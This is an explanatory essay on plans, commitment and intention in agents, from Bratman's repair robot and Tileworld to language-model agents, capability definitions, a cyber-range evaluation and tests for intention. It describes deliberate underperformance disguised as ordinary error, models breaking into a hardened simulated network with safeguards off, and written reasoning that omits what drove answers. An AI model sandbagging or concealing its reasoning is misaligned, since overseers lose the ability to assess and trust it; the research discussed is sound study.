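### Rosie the repair robot

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the system with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen. It believes picture tubes often burn out, so it decides to replace the tube and brings a new one.

When Rosie arrives, it finds that someone has turned the contrast right down. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up. That option is incompatible with Rosie's intention to fix the screen by replacing the tube, so the filter would normally discard it. But turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing a tube, and this triggers the override. Rosie then deliberates between the two options, chooses to turn up the contrast, and drops its earlier intention.

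Suppose instead that the tube really is faulty, and that Rosie finds a different kind of spare at the site, slightly better than the one it brought. Using that spare is incompatible with Rosie's plan and doesn't trigger the override, so Rosie never compares the two and installs the worse tube. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the gain would have been worth the time spent comparing them.

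Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders in response to an incompatible option, and *bold* when it doesn't. Rosie's six cases are:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | yes | It switches to a much cheaper repair, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | yes | It switches, but the gain is smaller than the cost of deciding, so caution doesn't pay |
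| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | yes | It keeps its plan and has wasted time, so caution doesn't pay |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the new one | no | It would have kept its plan anyway, so boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | no | It misses a worthwhile change, so boldness doesn't pay |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | no | It misses a change that wasn't worth the time, so boldness pays |

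No override can avoid all the bad cases. If tubes are expensive, it may make sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one, but then it will sometimes waste time on old tubes that aren't worth repairing. If we make the override stricter to prevent this, Rosie will miss some savings. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it stricter after too much fruitless deliberation and looser after too many missed opportunities.

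They didn't specify what conditions the override should contain. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For Rosie, this might be the price of parts, since it can see at once that turning a knob requires no parts. This rule is easy to apply, but an agent following it would miss an option that was slightly better in many respects but not much better in any.

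### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette 1990) tests a version of this system in a simulated world. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points. Holes differ in how many points they are worth, and they appear and disappear while the agent is thinking. The override brings a new hole to the agent's attention only if its score exceeds that of the current hole by more than a set threshold. Raising this threshold makes the agent bolder.

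Pollack and Ringuette point out that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. An agent that can compare two holes almost instantly may as well compare them. Cariani replies that many planning tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, are not this simple.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published further experiments in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simpler Tileworld, in which the agent only had to reach the holes. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. The boldest agents finished each plan before making another, while the most cautious reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing the points it scored by the points available.

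Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. Longer planning times made the cautious agents do worse, because they planned so often.

To see why, suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one second, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 seconds. A cautious agent plans before every step, so it takes 24 seconds. If the hole lasts for 20 seconds, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole disappears after four seconds, the bold agent has taken two steps and will walk the other six for nothing, while the cautious agent will find out the next time it plans.

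Some policies fall between these two extremes. Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better if they reconsidered when the hole they were heading for disappeared, since that made their plan pointless. These agents still ignored most other changes. They differ from other bold agents much as single-minded commitment differs from blind commitment in Rao and Georgeff's logic.

### Where decision problems come from

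In Tileworld, the experimenters decide what counts as an option, but outside the laboratory an agent has to work out for itself which options to compare. Roy (2005) argues in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that for bounded agents this task is as important as finding the best option.

Roy first considers ideal agents, who have unlimited memory and can calculate anything effortlessly. For them, a plan is just a strategy. It specifies what to do even at points the agent will never reach if she follows it, so it has no gaps to fill. An ideal agent also doesn't need to filter options later or reconsider, because before starting she took into account everything she might learn.

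For Roy, a bounded agent can't handle decision problems above a certain size and may be unable to rank some outcomes against each other. Suppose a couple are deciding between a football match and a concert. Each gets 2 units of satisfaction if they both go to the match, 1 if they both go to the concert, and 0 if they go to different events. The woman chooses first, and the man sees her choice. She can work out that he will follow her to either event, so she chooses the match.

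This is easy because the evening has already been narrowed to two options. She could also work at home, visit her mother or go out with other friends. With three ways of getting there and four shirts, there are also twelve ways of going to either event. Roy suggests that her prior intentions narrow the options. If she already intends to go to one of the events, she can rule out staying at home, and she can treat all twelve ways of going to the concert as one option, because her intention doesn't distinguish between them. She is also more likely to be able to rank two options than dozens.

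Roy conjectures that intentions usually keep decision problems small by ruling out some options and grouping others together. A general intention, such as getting a PhD, rules out few options but groups many together, while a precise one groups few together but rules out most of the others.

Intentions can also help people solve a problem once they have set it up. Suppose the man has to choose without knowing what the woman has chosen. Each should go to the match or the concert, whichever the other chooses, so working out the best reply to each choice isn't enough. In *Thinking before Acting*, Roy (2008) studies how intentions help people coordinate in such games. If each knows that the other intends to go to the match, they both know where to go.

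A difficulty with Roy's account is that an agent who can't handle a huge set of options presumably can't go through it to remove most of them. Roy acknowledges this and suggests that the filtering may be unconscious, or that the agent may start with a few options and add more. The 1988 system works in the second way, because the means-end reasoner and the opportunity analyser propose particular options and never list everything the agent could do. This makes the problem manageable, but the agent can overlook a good option if neither process proposes it.

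### A stricter policy for machines

Bratman thinks a person should reconsider her plan when doing so would obviously be worthwhile. He conjectures that the designer of a planning machine, who chooses a general policy for its long-run results and builds it in, can leave out this exception for obvious cases if the machine does better overall without it. For example, a household robot might always keep an agreement to mow the lawn on Sunday, even when mowing no longer benefited its owner. Neighbours who knew this would be more willing to help the owner on Saturday. Bratman doesn't claim that leaving out the exception would always be best, since that also depends on the results.

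The conjecture is about machines that only carry out a policy. A machine that asked why it should mow the lawn this Sunday would seem to face the same difficulty as a person.

### Agents built on language models

Researchers have recently returned to these questions with agents built on large language models, which write out their reasoning as text before they act. Most tests of such agents pause the world while the model reasons, but Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used three games that move on after the model has produced a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text). If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

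One study compared agents that had to answer within each step of a game with agents that could think for several steps and then carry out a plan. The planning agents' average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1 as the time per step, measured in tokens, fell from 32,000 to 4,000. In one game of Snake, a planning agent crashed into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. The quick agents coped with time pressure, but their score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. When an agent ran both kinds of reasoning at once, its score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 on the hard games. Its quick part could read the slower part's unfinished reasoning and adjust it to the latest position.

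Boldness is a problem for the planning agents, which resemble the bold agents in Tileworld. Their plans can also be out of date before they take the first step, so they also need to notice changes while they are still deliberating.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to reason while games of Snake and Frogger kept running. A version trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The version trained on running games, which received new observations as it reasoned and faced gradually increasing time pressure, lost 18% on familiar kinds of task and 31% on a new kind. In Snake, the new observations helped most when the agent had more time, raising its score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50. An agent presumably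 gains little from new information if it has no time to think about it.

Reconsidering a plan can do harm even when nothing changes while the agent thinks. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent made a new plan in a maze-like search task and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better than agents that planned at every step or never. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step was the most likely to retrace its path. Delay can't explain these results, because both environments paused during planning. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that each new plan may be inconsistent with the last, so the agent keeps changing direction. The robot that kept switching between two good recipes had the same problem, so a faster processor wouldn't have helped it.

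Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had more success by first training a model on examples that mixed planning with acting, and then rewarding it for doing well in Crafter. The second stage modestly raised the rate at which the model completed its plans, from 16% to 20%, and the rate at which it appropriately dropped them, from 35% to 41%, as judged by another language model.

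Other studies disagree about how often to replan. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that an agent in a simulated household-style grid did best when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered its success rate by about 15% and led it to take longer routes. However, the agent had been trained with an update at every step, so it may have had no practice at following an older plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) finds that on well-defined tasks with data, agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used fewer tokens. Such tasks suit long plans because little is likely to change while the agent carries them out.

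Some robots now have something like the 1988 override. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot consults its planning model only when a signal about its progress suggests that something is wrong. It called the model fewer than two times per attempt, compared with between 57 and 110 times when it checked every five steps. When the robot asked for a new plan, it went on to succeed in between 34% and 61% of attempts, depending on which model controlled its movements. These figures don't measure how many of the failures more frequent checks would have prevented.

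Designers often choose the interval between plans without testing it. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) calls the choice "often an afterthought", and *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists it as an open question. The second paper suggests no fixed interval will suit every situation. A robot arm moving through empty space can safely follow its plan for longer than one touching something fragile, and a robot has more reason to check its plan before an action it can't undo.

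## Ability and intention in trained AI systems

In the 1988 design, a robot like Rosie stores its adopted plans in a list, so an engineer could look up what it intends. Nobody writes such a list for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and people then have to work out from its behaviour what it can do and whether it intends anything.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

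Harding and Sharadin say in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that engineers mostly rely on a version of the existential analysis. On this view, a model can do A if it reliably does A under some background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's output. One success isn't enough, because a program that picked words at random could give any answer by luck.

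Harding and Sharadin think that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin always tells Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels. He hasn't shown that he can detect forgeries. BERT, a language model, similarly did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but in 2019 researchers found that it owed much of its score to crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

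Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition adapted from the conditional analysis of human ability:

A model can do A if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably does A, across tasks of kind A, whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing A.

The "if" clause stands in for "if the model tried", without assuming that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether the clause is met. An output is directed at A if it changes when we change the input in ways that matter to A, and stays the same when we change the input in other ways. Suppose a model answers 57 when we ask for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when we change 23 to 24, and still answer 57 when we write "plus" instead of the symbol. If the prompt began "Whatever I ask, output 57", changing the numbers would make no difference, so the answer would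 be correct but not directed at adding.

To evaluate a model, we discard the outputs that fail this test and count successes among the rest. For example, if a model refuses 40 sums out of 100 and gets 57 of the other 60 right, it has answered 57% of the questions correctly but succeeded in 95% of its attempts. If it had attempted only three, getting all three right would be weak evidence of ability.

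This distinction helps explain what prompting and training do. Putting solved examples in a prompt makes the model more likely to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training on human preferences makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech, but probably doesn't remove the ability, since a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. If a perfect filter blocked every hateful output, the model would keep the general ability but couldn't exercise it in that setting, like a tennis player without a racquet.

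But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Like Larry with his red sweets, the model might succeed if it tried, but it couldn't try. Harding and Sharadin accept that we would want to say it had lost the ability. They suggest borrowing the requirement that some available action would lead to the result, and measuring how available an action is by how likely the model is to perform it. Ability would then depend partly on inclination, although the main attraction of the account was that it kept the two apart.

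### Why a model might fail

A model's failure on a single task may have nothing to do with its ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the output, ambiguous wording and mistakes by the software that reads the answers as other possible causes, and recommends looking for patterns across groups of similar tasks.

A model's wrong answer may result from an error at an earlier step. If it gives the wrong total for a bill in a photograph, it may be unable to add, or it may have misread the prices. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) separates these causes by measuring the model's chance of success when it works alone, when it is given the correct results of the earlier steps, and when it is given false ones. If the model gets the total right once it has the correct prices, the error was in reading them.

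Poor prompting can also hide an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. It can be hard to tell the two apart, because a model that fails with a hundred prompts might succeed with the next one.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Suppose a model can add but always gives answers that are one too high. It answers 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and rewording the question makes no difference. By the behavioural test, it is trying to add and failing, so we would conclude that it can't add. Harding and Sharadin's definition relies on the *best* explanation, and "it adds and then adds one" predicts the answers better than "it tries to add". But if the model made its deliberate mistakes look like ordinary ones, its answers alone might never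 show that the mistakes were deliberate. Harding and Sharadin note that researchers may have to look inside a model to find out what it is doing. They also suggest that if a very small amount of further training makes a model succeed, it probably had the ability already.

### What one evaluation held fixed

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describe the conditions:

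| Condition | In this evaluation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | recover one administrator's scrambled password | whether the models could achieve other goals |
| Tools and access | a computer on the network, no login details and no internet; a setup error also exposed internal services | whether the models could have got in from outside |
| Safeguards | off | what the public versions would do |
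| Defenders | automated protection but no security team | whether a team would have stopped the attack |
| Completed runs | GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 out of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11 | how often they would fail over hundreds of runs |
| Typical time and cost | 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | what a model could do with more |

The successes show that the models can do this under these conditions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, but this doesn't show that it can't do it, because AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also regards the newer models' results as a minimum. This is what we should expect if "can" means that suitable conditions exist, because one set of conditions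 is then enough to establish an ability, but all of them must be ruled out to establish an inability.

The number of runs also matters. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. On an easier network, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 attempts out of 10. Whether we say that it "can" break into that network depends on how much reliability we require. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum chance of success to exclude lucky guesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks, but on another it reports that the model solved 20 out of 22 at least once. Counting tasks solved at least once can give a much higher figure. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That higher figure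 may still be the relevant one for an attacker who can make ten attempts.

### Acting in order to bring something about

We can know that a model is able to break into a network without knowing what it is aiming at when it acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

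In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 60, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage leaves him 40 better off. If he would get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth nothing and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

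Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and with only one of these benefits she would keep her money. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent following policy π intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

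expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would make them

and no smaller set would do. The last condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but which plays no part in her decision. The definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where they matter to the choice. If a video app earns credit for viewing time and a user falls asleep with it running, the app didn't intend that viewing time, because it would have got it whatever it showed.

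This definition separates Bratman's two bombers without stipulating what each intends. Strategic Bomber could stay at home if the factory were going to be destroyed anyway, but he would still bomb it if the children were going to die anyway. Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly if the children's deaths were guaranteed, because he needs only their deaths to frighten the enemy.

### Testing a language model for intentions

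The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which we can't observe directly in a trained model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, on which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however we change its circumstances, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

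Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for intention. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended an aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple control shows that naming just any fruit wasn't enough to change the model's behaviour.

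A third test went less well. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations, and in both the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The model may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or the sentence may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

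The same worry applies to the ambulance case, because telling a model that something has happened also gives it new text, and language models are sensitive to small changes in text. The demonstrations used a few conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would have changed its answer after an irrelevant sentence or between two runs of the same prompt. A stronger test would repeat each version many times and compare the effects of the sentence that guarantees the outcome with those of several that don't.

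### How far a policy favours an outcome

Filip Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, measures evidence of intention by degrees. It applies to agents in Markov decision processes, which are models that give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let P(π) be the chance that an agent following policy π reaches a certain outcome from a given state, and let P(min) and P(max) be the lowest and highest chances under any policy we allow for comparison. Then:

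agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(π) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

If the chance of the outcome ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the agent's policy gives 0.7, agency is 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.75, which means the policy is three quarters of the way up the range. When agency is zero, the agent's choice makes no difference to the chance of the outcome, and the quotient is undefined.

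To assess a series of states, we average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more agency. Suppose that in a second state the chances range only from 0.5 to 0.6 and the policy gives 0.5. The quotient there is zero, but it gets little weight because the agent could barely change the chances. The weighted average is about 0.67, whereas a simple average would be 0.375.

The thesis applies this to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient for hitting the pedestrian was 0.73, but average agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. Cano Córdoba then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the view. Over the original crash and 20 variations, the quotient was 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, which met the thresholds he had chosen for evidence of intention. He had programmed the car to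 hit the pedestrian if it could. In a comparison of three drivers, this car scored 0.86 and a cautious one 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, which gave no verdict even after 100 scenarios.

The quotient doesn't account for the agent's beliefs. If a car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, it will seem to be speeding deliberately. The quotient also doesn't distinguish aims from side effects. If bombing the factory is certain to kill the children and staying at home would spare them, Strategic Bomber's quotient for killing them is 1, the same as Terror Bomber's. The quotient measures how strongly a policy favours an outcome, while Ward and colleagues' definition concerns whether the outcome is a reason for choosing the policy. An investigator could use the quotient to find outcomes worth testing, then guarantee each one whatever the agent does and see whether the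 agent changes its policy.

### Do such systems have intentions?

On an interpretationist view, associated with Daniel Dennett, a system has an intention if attributing one is a good way to predict and explain what it does. Harding and Sharadin's stand-in for trying and the behavioural test for intention are both close to this view. An obvious objection is that it counts too many systems as having intentions. A thermostat turns the heating off if the sun is going to keep the room warm anyway, so it seems to intend that the room be warm. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A thermostat with a cut wire won't look for another way to heat the room, whereas GPT-4 found new hints when the user mentioned an apple. The interpretationist can call this a difference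 of degree.

Bratman's theory requires more, because an intention has to settle a question, resist reconsideration and guide further planning. Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, including its future actions. But a policy is only a rule for what to do in each situation, and an agent could follow it by working out afresh at every step what is best, without being committed to anything. The thesis defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This definition resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment, but an agent that recalculated at every step could also satisfy this definition.

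A better test for Bratman's kind of intention would start with two equally good options, like Ann's two basketball courts. We could have a model choose one and tell a friend, then make the other slightly better and see whether the model keeps to its choice and rejects conflicting requests. The banana test doesn't show this stability, because the instruction stayed in the conversation throughout. If the goal disappears when we delete the instruction, the commitment belongs at most to the model together with its text. It may still count as an intention, since people also rely on diaries, but someone else can easily remove it.

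Sceptics doubt that such words apply at all. Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with terms like "believes", "knows" and "intends". Ward and colleagues answer that a definition we can test in behaviour lets us use "intends" precisely. Their definition answers the complaint that the word is vague, but it won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that intending requires more than the right pattern of behaviour. I think the interpretationist has the better case for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, because we need to know the pattern to predict what a system will do when we block its path. But the same evidence gives little support to the claim that language models have intentions of Bratman's kind.

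### Plans inside a model and plans on the page

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found activity representing the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

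The model therefore had an internal state that represented a goal, came before the action and shaped the steps towards it, much as an intention does. It was not just choosing one word at a time and finding a rhyme at the end. But the plan covered a single line of verse, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep to it when a better option came up.

A model's written plan is weaker evidence of intention than its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. It wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. But it had been told to reason towards the goal of getting the user to say "banana", and the text might only have described how to reach that goal. The model's next step is stronger evidence, because once the user said "monkey", it turned to getting the user to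 say "banana".

Models often don't do what they have written, as Paglieri and colleagues found with their agents in Crafter. Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. To find out whether a model has adopted a written plan, we can change a step in the text and see whether the model's later actions change to match.
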